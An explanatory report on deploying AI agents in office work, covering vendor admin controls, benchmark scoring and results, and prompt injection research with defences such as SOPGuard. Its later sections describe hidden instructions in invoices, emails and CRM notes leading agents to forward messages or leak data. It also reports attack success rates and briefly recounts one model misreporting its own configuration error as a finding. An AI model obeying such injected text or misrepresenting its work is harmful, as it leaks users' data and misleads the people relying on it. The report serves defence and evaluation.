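In March 2026, HubSpot introduced a setting that lets administrators require review before an agent writes to a CRM record, or let certain changes skip review, according to *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents*, a blog post by the vendor Rework. Rework advises companies to set this by field and action, because an updated job title is a small risk while a wrong deal stage can distort sales forecasts and commissions. It also warns that approval controls don't help with a bad change that someone notices a week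 later.

HubSpot's current guide lists separate statuses for runs in progress and runs waiting for approval. It explains how to refine, export and share a run, but not how to stop one. Customers can limit how many credits, HubSpot's unit of payment, an agent can use. This is a poor substitute for a way to stop a run, because the agent can do plenty of damage before it reaches the limit.

There is still little public evidence of testing. HubSpot's trust centre page, *Breeze Agents*, names the same three security frameworks for each of 14 agents but gives no test methods or results. The agents carry very different risks, since one writes social media posts and another answers buyers' questions about prices and discounts. Staufer and colleagues also found that an outside firm had carried out penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, but that HubSpot hadn't published the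 method or results. HubSpot may well share more with large customers in private, which an audit of public documents would miss.

### New controls for administrators

The approval and stop controls in the Index mostly serve the person using or building an agent. A company with hundreds of agents also needs someone who can find them all and switch any of them off. Several vendors added or expanded tools for this in 2026.

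Microsoft's product for managing agents is Agent 365, which became generally available on 1 May 2026. Its core is a registry of the organisation's agents. Microsoft says administrators can use it to install, publish, block, unblock or delete an agent, or assign it to a new owner. Reassignment is useful when the employee who built an agent leaves but the agent still runs every time an email arrives. Administrators can also monitor what agents do, and can apply policies and audit activity through Purview, Microsoft's data-protection service.

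A registry doesn't help with agents that nobody has registered. An employee can install OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a work laptop without telling the IT department. At the May release, Microsoft (2026) let customers in its early-access Frontier programme see which Windows devices were running OpenClaw and block "common ways" of running it. Microsoft planned to extend detection to other agents, including Claude Code. Less common ways of running OpenClaw may go unblocked, and the announcement covers only Windows devices, so an empty list would be weak evidence that employees aren't using unapproved agents.

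For browser agents, the most useful new control is often a list of permitted sites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* says that owners of Team and Enterprise plans decide whether employees can install the Claude browser extension and which sites it can access. The accounts department's administrator could allow Norfield's portal and leave out the bank and the payroll system, but a list of sites can't let the agent read an invoice while preventing it from disputing one.

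Perplexity's browser, which the Index found to have high autonomy and little safety disclosure, now has a version for companies called Comet Enterprise. According to Fla, in *Perplexity launches Comet Enterprise, a secure AI browser for teams*, a short notice on a software directory, it has detailed administrator controls and audit logs, and IT departments can install it with their usual device-management tools. It also works with CrowdStrike Falcon, a security product, to detect and block phishing and malware. This protection addresses a different problem from an agent misunderstanding its task on a legitimate site. The audit logs could provide a separate record of the agent's actions, which a website's own log lacks.

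All these descriptions come from vendors or repeat what vendors have announced, and none includes a measurement of how well the controls work. A company can check some of the descriptions before relying on them. An administrator could start a harmless test agent on a long task, block it in the registry halfway through, and see whether the block stops the current run or only prevents the next one. The audit log should then show each action the agent took before the block, including any that failed.

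## Controlled tests of whether agents finish the job

Vendors' documents describe what an agent can do and who can stop it, but rarely how often it gets the work right. Researchers measure this with controlled tests, or benchmarks, in which different agents attempt the same tasks. In tests published between September and December 2026, the success rate of the best agent in each test (the share of tasks it completed in full) ranged from 2.7% to 85.5%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and scoring rules.

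### Task, environment and grader

A test has three parts. The task is the request the agent receives. The environment is the software and data the agent works with, which can be the live web or a copy that researchers reset before each attempt. The grader decides whether the agent succeeded, and can be a program, a person or another language model.

Researchers could turn the invoice job into a test. They would give the agent the accounts department's request, the 40 PDFs and a copy of Norfield's portal. The grader would check that the agent's list contains NF-2217 and NF-2231 and no other invoices, and that nothing on the portal has changed. The researchers would know the right answer because they had planted the two discrepancies themselves, whereas with the company's real folder, someone would have to do the job first to find out.

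Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, built a test along these lines at Salesforce, which sells CRM software. It has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including customer support, payments and travel, and all the records are invented. A language model, GPT-5 mini, plays the customer and responds to whatever the agent writes. Each task has its own list of requirements, which can cover:

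- the tool calls the agent must make, with their inputs and order
- what the records must contain afterwards
- what the agent must tell the customer
- what it must not do or change

The agent passes if it meets every requirement on the list. A program checks most of the requirements against the recorded tool calls and the final database, and GPT-5 mini judges only the wording of replies.

In one attempt, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was fine and it had made the required calls in the right order, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Only the database check caught the mistake. Across the sixteen systems in the first round, 650 attempts passed the check on the reply but failed the task, about 10% of all attempts that had such a check. In most of these failures, the agent had left out a required operation or hadn't repeated it often enough.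 A company that judged its agent only by its replies would miss them.

### Full success, partial credit and pass^k

Suppose the invoice agent spots NF-2217 but wrongly reports that NF-2231 matches. It has classified 39 of the 40 invoices correctly, so it could score 97.5% with partial credit but would score zero if the grader required full success. Partial credit is a reasonable guide to how much work is left if an employee is going to check the list anyway, but full success matters more if the list goes straight to Norfield.

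Partial credit also depends on how the grader groups its checks. In the September 2026 test by Gill and colleagues, agents researched a topic on the live web and turned the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task had about 25 checks, grouped into about six milestones. The best agent was Perplexity's Comet, running Claude Opus 4.7, and its 110 products earned four very different scores:

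| What counts | Comet's score |
|---|---|
| Tasks with every check passed | 2.7% |
| Milestones with every check passed | 35.4% |
| Individual checks passed | 64.7% |
| Share of checks passed within each milestone, averaged over milestones | 70.0% |

One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks, but its layout was so bad that Gill and colleagues called it "practically unusable".

Neither full success nor partial credit shows whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Pass^k, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in every one of *k* attempts, measures this. If an agent completes task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and there are *N* tasks, then

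average success = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ and pass^*k* = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ^*k*.

Two agents can both average 80% over 100 tasks but differ in pass^3, the average chance of completing a task in all three of three attempts. If one agent has an 80% chance on every task, its pass^3 is 0.8³, or 51%. If the other always completes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, its pass^3 is 80%.

A similarly named measure, pass@k, counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it makes an unreliable system look better than it is. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes a test in which the company's largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, had to find controls in 564 screenshots, three times each. The model was right at least once on 94% of the screenshots and right every time on 87%. The 94% figure is useful only if a person or program can tell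 which of the three attempts is right.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any error ruins the job, then it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds about 36% of the time. If the software checks each step and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the same job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

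| Success per step | 20 steps | 83 steps, as in the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 82% | 43% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% |

To finish the invoice job nine times out of ten, the agent could make only one unrepaired error in about 790 steps.

This formula underestimates an agent's chance of success when the agent can fix its errors, such as the rejected date at step 3 of the invoice job, and overestimates it when one error leads to others. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's record can do every later step correctly and still get the whole job wrong.

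Errors also share causes. An agent will probably read the date format the same way on all 40 invoices, so it will get either every date right or every date wrong. The formula treats the dates as 40 independent risks. When errors share a cause, runs with no errors are more common than the formula predicts, but the bad runs contain many more errors.

Another weakness of the 82% figure is the assumption that the checks repair every kind of error equally well. A model that misreads a faint digit may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own reading, as agents often did with the scanned accounts in Tambi and colleagues' test.

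The number of steps in a task may matter less than what they involve. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on tasks that required, on average, seven complicated actions, such as dragging a map, and four steps of visual reading. Agents scored high on some tasks and low on others across the whole range of complexity. A single hard step, such as reading a value from a chart, could ruin an otherwise simple task.

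NorthCUA-Pro's attempts on websites give some support to both views. Successful attempts had a median of 10 model decisions and failed ones had a median of 15.5, but 24 successful attempts took at least 50. Some failed attempts were also probably long because the agent was stuck and kept trying things. The formula is a good reason to be cautious about long unattended jobs, but a buyer can't use it to calculate a success rate from a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy per step.

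### Failures that come back on the same tasks

Banerjee and colleagues ran each of their 555 tasks three times on every system. The paper is from December 2026 but doesn't include the very latest models. These five systems had the highest average success.

| System | Average success | Passed in all three rounds (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% |
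| GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.8% | 72.4% |

If all the tasks were equally hard for Gemini 3.8 Flash and its attempts were independent, its pass^3 would be 0.855³, or about 63%. The actual figure is 15 points higher because its failures cluster on particular tasks. It passed 434 tasks in all three attempts. On the other 121, it succeeded in only a third of its attempts. The counts for the three rounds imply that it failed between 30 and 60 tasks all three times. With equally hard tasks and independent attempts, it would have failed only about two tasks all three times.

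This means the agent's success rate on an individual job is rarely close to 85.5%. It is higher on most tasks and much lower on a minority, so a buyer needs to find out which of the company's jobs belong to that minority. In the first round, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.5% of the payment tasks but only 63.2% of the customer-support tasks. A company that buys it for customer support should expect a success rate closer to 63.2%.

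Retries are also less useful when failures cluster. If an agent fails on a supplier's unusual invoice format, a second attempt will probably fail too, so the company would do better to send those invoices to a person. Doing so can improve results a lot if someone can recognise the hard cases before the agent starts. The 434 reliable tasks are easy to pick out after three rounds, but a fourth round would probably produce a few failures even among those.

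The buyer's own trial should therefore repeat each case several times and sort the results by type of job. It should also include more cases than many demonstrations do, because an agent that succeeds on 30 out of 30 different cases could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%.

Comparing several products on the same cases is also worthwhile, because products with equal scores can have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 tasks in the first round. There were 181 tasks that at least one of them failed, but only 34 that all three failed.

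Some of the persistent failures may be due to flaws in the test. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that a reference solution could pass every task, so no task was impossible. But a task's list of requirements could still reject another good solution, and a sensible agent that used that solution would fail in every round.

The same test measures rule-breaking separately from task completion. In the first round, 165 tasks had explicit prohibitions, such as a ban on touching another customer's record. The sixteen systems respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in 66.8%. On tasks without prohibitions, they succeeded 82.1% of the time. Most failures on the restricted tasks were therefore unfinished or incorrect work, although the systems still broke rules fairly often, in about one attempt in eleven. A system may also comply because it does too little.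 Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions, at 95.2%, but ranked fourteenth of the sixteen for completed tasks and made the fewest tool calls.

### One website or several

Salesforce's test gives agents clean, structured tools. A browser agent has to find the same functions on a page. WebArena-Verified measures this with 812 tasks on copies of websites, including a forum and the administration pages of a shop. The *NorthCUA Technical Report*, from November 2026, includes these success rates:

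| System | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.8% |

The NorthCUA team ran all four itself, so its competitors may not have had the set-up that suits them best. The gap between NorthCUA-Pro and GPT-6 Astra is small enough that a different set-up could reverse it.

The difference between single-site and multi-site tasks is much larger. NorthCUA-Pro completed 583 of 764 tasks on a single site (76.3%), but only 17 of 48 tasks that involved more than one (35.4%). Forty-eight tasks is a small sample, but a gap of 41 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Having to do two tasks instead of one does not seem to explain the whole gap either, since two independent tasks at 76.3% each would both succeed 58% of the time. Agents probably also lose or confuse information as they carry it from one site to the next.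 Checking a supplier's portal against the company's own accounting site is an example of a multi-site task.

NorthCUA-Pro also had trouble detecting when a requested control was missing. In the screenshot test, it located 91.7% of the controls that were present, but identified missing ones as absent only 75.9% of the time. An agent that makes this mistake on a live page will click on something else.

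Xu and colleagues tested five commercial browser agents on live websites in November and December 2025, using 198 tasks that typically involved three sites each. A judge based on GPT-4o scored the results. Manus had the highest rate of full success, at 8.0%, followed by Fellou at 7.0% and Comet at 6.0%. Several of the researchers were working at FellouAI, which makes Fellou. These products have had a year to improve, so the scores are weak evidence of what the agents can do now.

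The human baseline still helps interpret the scoring. Twelve computer science graduate students had an hour for each task and fully succeeded on only 10.0%. They could usually perform each action but tended to miss one requirement in a long list. The time limit, which Xu and colleagues partly blame, is a weak explanation because the students spent an average of only 16 minutes on a task.

Comet's 8% and the students' 10% don't show that agents browse about as well as people. Comet fully completed fewer tasks than the students but scored higher on partial credit, 48% to 35%, so the ranking depends on the scoring method. A computer science student's 16-minute attempt is also a poor measure of how well employees do their own jobs. The students' low score mainly shows that the pass rule is severe, so a low score for an agent is weak evidence that it's useless.

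### Research that ends in a usable product

Office work often ends in a document that someone else has to use, and many versions of it may be acceptable. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets fixed requirements but accepts any answer that meets them. In one of its 77 tasks, the agent must find one to three studio flats to rent. It may choose any flats, as long as the costs add up, stay within the limits and match the listings it cites.

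The grader runs programmed checks, compares claims with the cited pages, and uses GPT-5.4 to score each part of the product. To pass, the agent needs at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every part. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in Claude Code, came first with 54.5%. Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.3% of attempts passed. Even the better agents lost most of their points on research, often because a claim went beyond what the cited page supported. Such errors are easy to miss because the link works and the page is about the right subject.

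Gill and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks, each of which they estimate would take a person over two hours. Only Comet fully completed any. It completed three, all text documents, and none of the spreadsheets or slide decks. The other agents were ChatGPT Atlas and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in an open-source harness. The test has no independent human baseline, because having one person attempt every task would have cost about $5,000, but one of the researchers completed each task while building the test, so the tasks are possible.

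A test with older models illustrates the mistakes behind such scores. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on customer support tasks at an invented retailer of computer parts. In December 2025, the best of them, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks. Weaker models often had trouble using the tools. GPT-4o, for example, looked for high-priority tickets by entering "high" as the ticket's status. Other models chose the right tools but didn't adapt when a search failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database stored as "VortexLabs". It got no results and told the customer that the shop didn't carry those graphics cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

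Stronger models more often failed to draw an obvious conclusion. For example, GPT-5 was asked to find the tickets that were really returns. It read one in which a customer asked for a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier, but left it out. Every tool call had worked, so no error message would have alerted anyone to the mistake.

### The newest models on long office tasks

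OSWorld 2.0 is a test of 108 long tasks on a computer desktop. According to the NorthCUA report's comparison of published results, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in full and scored 77.9% with partial credit. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% in full and scored 68.3% with partial credit.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes a task, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes. These scores probably include partial credit for unfinished tasks, because the NorthCUA comparison lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7% with partial credit but only 27.3% for full success. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably finishes far fewer than 72.6% of the tasks.

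Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work and held them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 results. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back everything the models produced.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which a hurried reader could easily have believed.

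The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capability. None of the six met the employee standard, so a high rank on general tests didn't guarantee work Epoch could use without corrections.

Epoch's test is biased against agents, though. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can already do, the score will stay below 100% however much of Epoch's work agents take over. The test also covers only one research organisation, whose tasks, such as planning experiments, have little in common with matching invoices.

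The choice of tasks can change the ranking as well. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in November 2026, but considered it bad at software engineering. Their test covers fields such as finance, law and chip design, where they expect leading models to matter most, and deliberately leaves out others such as government and real estate. A company should look at the results for its own kind of work before the overall ranking.

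### How far to trust the graders

Graders make mistakes too. Gill and colleagues had an expert review 100 of their grader's decisions, and the expert agreed with 82 of them. That may be acceptable for partial credit, where errors in both directions partly cancel out. But errors accumulate when a product must pass every check. If a grader wrongly rejects just 3% of correct items, a perfect product with 25 checks passes only 47% of the time. Comet's true rate of full success could therefore be somewhat higher than 2.7%, but grader errors alone are unlikely to explain why it passed only 35.4% of the milestones.

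A grader can disagree with a person without being wrong. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and two people score the same parts of agents' products, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4's average agreement with the people was 0.63, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.64. Much of the uncertainty on these products seems to come from different ideas of what counts as good work, and a better grading model wouldn't remove it.

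GPT-5.4 did less well when it checked claims against web pages, where its agreement with people was 0.71, compared with 0.81 between people. Web pages also change. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same finished work after 20 days, the average score had dropped from 69.0% to 63.0%, and after 30 days it was 61.4%, because details such as prices and availability no longer matched. Scores from live-web tests are therefore comparable only if researchers graded the agents at about the same time.

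Simulated customers add another source of variation, but the average success rate is much more reliable than the result on any one task. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced the model that played the customer, average success changed by no more than two points, while between 7% and 14% of individual results changed. When they repeated the test with the same simulator, 5% to 10% of individual results changed.

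### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Typical task | Best full success |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, December 2026 | Handle a customer's request with structured tools | 85.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| WebArena-Verified, November 2026 | Complete a request on a copy of a website | 73.9%, NorthCUA-Pro |
| Huang and colleagues, November 2026 | Research the live web and deliver a choice, plan or file | 54.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 |
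| OSWorld 2.0, as listed in November 2026 | Complete a long job on a computer desktop | 41.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, late 2025 | Combine information from several live websites | 8.0%, Manus |
| Gill and colleagues, September 2026 | Research the web and build a document, spreadsheet or slide deck | 2.7%, Comet |

Task length explains a good part of this. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, the systems averaged two to eight tool calls per task, while Gill and colleagues set jobs that would take a person over two hours. Longer jobs also tend to have more requirements, and under all-or-nothing scoring each requirement is another chance to fail. The tasks near the top of the table mostly have clean tools or fixed copies of websites, while several lower down involve live pages, charts and layout.

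The harness can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 64.7% of Gill and colleagues' checks in Comet, but only 39.1% in the open-source harness, even with screenshots. Results also depend on the effort setting. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.9% of tasks at its lowest setting and 45.5% at its highest. A vendor might quote the score from the highest setting but run its product at the lowest to save money.

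The date is the hardest factor to separate from the others. The commercial agents in Xu and colleagues' test are a year older than the models at the top of the table, but they also faced much harder tasks, so the gap between 8.0% and 85.5% can't measure a year's progress. Measuring that would require running old and new models on the same test under the same conditions.

### What the tests leave out

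Xu and colleagues began with 139 popular websites and dropped 31 because they blocked automated visitors or required a login. This was reasonable, since they wanted to test the agents rather than the sites' defences. But most business portals, including Norfield's, require a login, so the study would have excluded them.

Huang and colleagues discarded attempts that ended in a timeout or technical failure, and reran them until one finished without interruption. A company would have to deal with those interruptions, possibly with the job half done. Gill and colleagues wrote instructions, averaging about 200 words, so that a careful person would need no further explanation. An employee is more likely to type "sort out the Norfield invoices" and expect the agent to know what that means.

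Damage outside the task is also easy to miss. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, only 45 of the 555 tasks include a check that specific protected records stayed the same. An agent that completes a refund correctly but also changes an unrelated address may pass. Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, a missing sentence in a reply counts as much as a duplicate payment. Like the other tests, this one mostly measures ordinary mistakes. Measuring how agents respond to hidden instructions in web pages and files requires separate tests.

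The cost of running the models varies a great deal. In the first round of Banerjee and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 3 cents a task and Claude Opus 5 about 34 cents, with nearly the same success rate. But this may be the smallest part of the total cost, since an employee's time usually costs far more. How much of that time an agent saves can't be worked out from the success rate alone.

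Suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to do a job and 10 minutes to check the agent's version, and the agent succeeds 75% of the time. If the employee redoes the failed jobs, each job takes an average of 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 17.5 minutes, which saves 12.5 minutes. If each failure takes two hours to fix, because the agent has already emailed the supplier, the average is 10 + 0.25 × 120 = 40 minutes, and the company would be better off without the agent. Both averages hold only if the employee spots every failure in those 10 minutes.

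## Hidden instructions in web pages and files: experiments and real cases

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, message or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Suppose a fraudster emails the accounts department an invoice that contains a line of white text on a white background. An employee would see an ordinary invoice, but an agent would also read the hidden line and might act on it.

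### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

At each step, the harness sends the model one sequence of tokens containing the standing instructions, the user's request and the earlier tool results. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's request priority over text from a tool. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and no software enforces it. A well-built database application sends commands and data separately so that a customer's name can't run as a command, but a language model has no separate input for data.

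Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result wouldn't work either. The invoice agent recovered from its rejected date by following the instruction in the portal's error message. The model has to judge which instructions help with the user's task, and an attacker can disguise a harmful instruction as a helpful one.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward internal messages. If the attack works, an agent asked only to summarise the inbox will also forward those messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

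Hidden instructions are harder to guard against when employees paste the text into a request themselves, because it arrives as part of the user's own message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became less resistant to instructions in pasted text. An employee who copies a supplier's email into the chat may therefore get less protection than one who lets the agent open the email.

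### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An injection can do the most harm when an agent can access private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and can send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The agents in the earlier examples differ in how many of these three features they have.

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send information out |
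|---|---|---|---|
| Web researcher with no logins | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contract search that replies only to the lawyer | Yes | Yes, because other companies wrote some of the text | No, if it can't open web addresses |
| Invoice agent | Yes | Yes, Norfield's PDFs and portal | Narrow: the values it enters in the portal's search |
| Browser agent in an employee's own browser | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent with no email tool can still leak information by typing it into a form or requesting a web address that contains it. Some chat windows also load images automatically, which sends a request to a server that an attacker may control.

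Removing an agent's ability to send data outside prevents most leaks, but an injected instruction can still make the agent delete a file, pay an invoice or give its user a false answer. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

Reco, a company that sells security software, demonstrated part of the problem with a Salesforce CRM agent running Claude Fable 5. Reco planted a false note in one company's record. While preparing a follow-up for that company, the agent obeyed the note and looked up another company's deals, although its instructions were to treat record contents as data. If the agent had put those details into the follow-up and the salesperson had sent it, the details would have leaked outside the business using the agent. This single vendor demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

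### Attack rates in 2026

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless you know whether it counts attempts or scenarios, how many tries the attacker got, and whether the attacker could adjust the attack to the system under test. The distinction between attempts and scenarios matters because an attacker who gets 200 tries at a scenario needs only one to work.

These are Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1. "Scenarios" counts those in which at least one attempt worked.

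| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | Reused attacks that worked on the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Operating a computer screen | Software optimised on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Coding | Software trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
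| Coding, stronger attacker | The same, with longer and more varied training | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |

The browser result is the most relevant to office work and the easiest to overrate. The attackers developed their attacks against a different model and didn't adapt them to the safeguards, so the 0% doesn't show how well the product would withstand adapted attacks. Even for attacks like the ones tested, the true success rate could still be nearly 3% of scenarios, because only 110 were tested. The coding attacker had an unrealistic advantage because it trained on the test scenarios. In the last row, the safeguards stopped most individual attempts, but the attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

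Another of Anthropic's safeguards made some of the attacks easier. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. In the browser test, this happened in about 16% of attempts, which included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of the attempts with an older model and 0.9% of the others. The scenarios in the two groups may have differed, so the older models may not explain the whole gap. In both coding tests, though, every successful attack was against the older model.

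The security firm Gray Swan runs a separate benchmark, created with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic, attackers had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the figure was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic published this comparison and ran its own models with their standard content filters, while the others may or may not have had extra safeguards. The gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason, but the benchmark covers coding, tool use and screen operation rather than browser agents specifically.

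Rates have fallen a long way since the start of the year. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier figures, gives these results for browser use:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% (1 of 148) | 0.00% |

These percentages all match whole numbers of scenarios out of 148, so they are probably rates per scenario. If so, the comparable figure for Fable 5.1 is 10 of 110, or 9.1%, which is higher than Mythos Preview's. But Anthropic has since changed the test, so the two figures can't show which model is more robust.

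Attack tests also go out of date. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic put the same model's rate at 4.8%. The Decoder also reported a rate of 0% for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but in the September test without safeguards, attacks worked in 7 of 110. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the September rates no longer describe the newest model.

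### How a 1% rate adds up

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacks succeeded 1% of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

Suppose that each time an agent reads a page or message containing an attack, the attack has a 1% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attacks works is

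1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Attacks the agent reads | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 120 | 70% |
| 500 | 99% |

Most pages and emails contain no attack, so a company also has to estimate how many do. If its agents read 10,000 pages and emails a month and one in 1,000 contains an attack, they encounter 120 attacks a year. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success that year is 70%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% would reduce that chance to 11%. The share of pages and emails that contain attacks is the least certain part of this estimate, because nobody has a good measure of it for ordinary office work.

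Repeated attacks on the same scenario don't succeed independently of each other. In browser tests of Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but this happened in 10. An older result shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it was operating a computer screen. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% by the tenth attempt. The actual figure was 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards.

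So the formula probably overstates the chance that a company suffers at least one successful attack. But clustering also means that an attack that works once will often work again. In the browser test, an average of nearly three attempts succeeded in each of the 10 vulnerable scenarios. A company that receives a thousand copies of one malicious email might see no successful attacks or dozens, even though the average rate is 1%.

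### Keeping websites apart

Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading data on another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. A script on a forum page, for example, can't read the bank account page open in the next tab. A person can still copy text from one page to the other.

A browser agent can also copy private data from one site to another. What it reads on a bank's site stays in its history when it moves to a forum, and the browser's same-origin policy doesn't apply because no script has crossed between the pages. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often an attacker could exploit this. In their June 2026 test, an agent first did a harmless task on a page with private data, such as a bank, email or HR page. It then did another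 harmless task on a page that resembled X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where the attacker had planted an instruction. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

Wang and colleagues tested 50 combinations of ten kinds of private page and five kinds of destination. They ran the open-source browsers 100 times on each combination. They had to operate Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas by hand, so they ran those only three times per combination, using attacks that a person had written in advance. Across all combinations, Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), and Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. The 150 runs are enough to show that leaks were common, but three runs per combination are far too few to compare individual combinations.

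BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, an open-source browser agent, leaked data in an average of 20% of runs on the Reddit pages and 98% on Google Forms. Forms exist to collect information, so a request for a card number probably looks less out of place there than in a comment thread. When software repeatedly tested and rewrote the attack, the average on the Reddit pages rose from 20% to over 50%.

BrowserOS also leaked data without any attacker when the destination page displayed the private page inside a frame and the user asked the agent to summarise everything and put the summary in a text box. The agent included the private data every time. This result has limited practical importance because many banks and email services forbid other sites to display their pages in frames. The agent leaked nothing when it visited the two pages one after the other with no planted instruction.

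Wang and colleagues then added a defence, SOPGuard, to BrowserOS. It works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, the browser labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from that data, such as a summary or an average, the model works out which sources it used, and the result inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent writes text into a page, the browser compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
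4. If they differ, the browser pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

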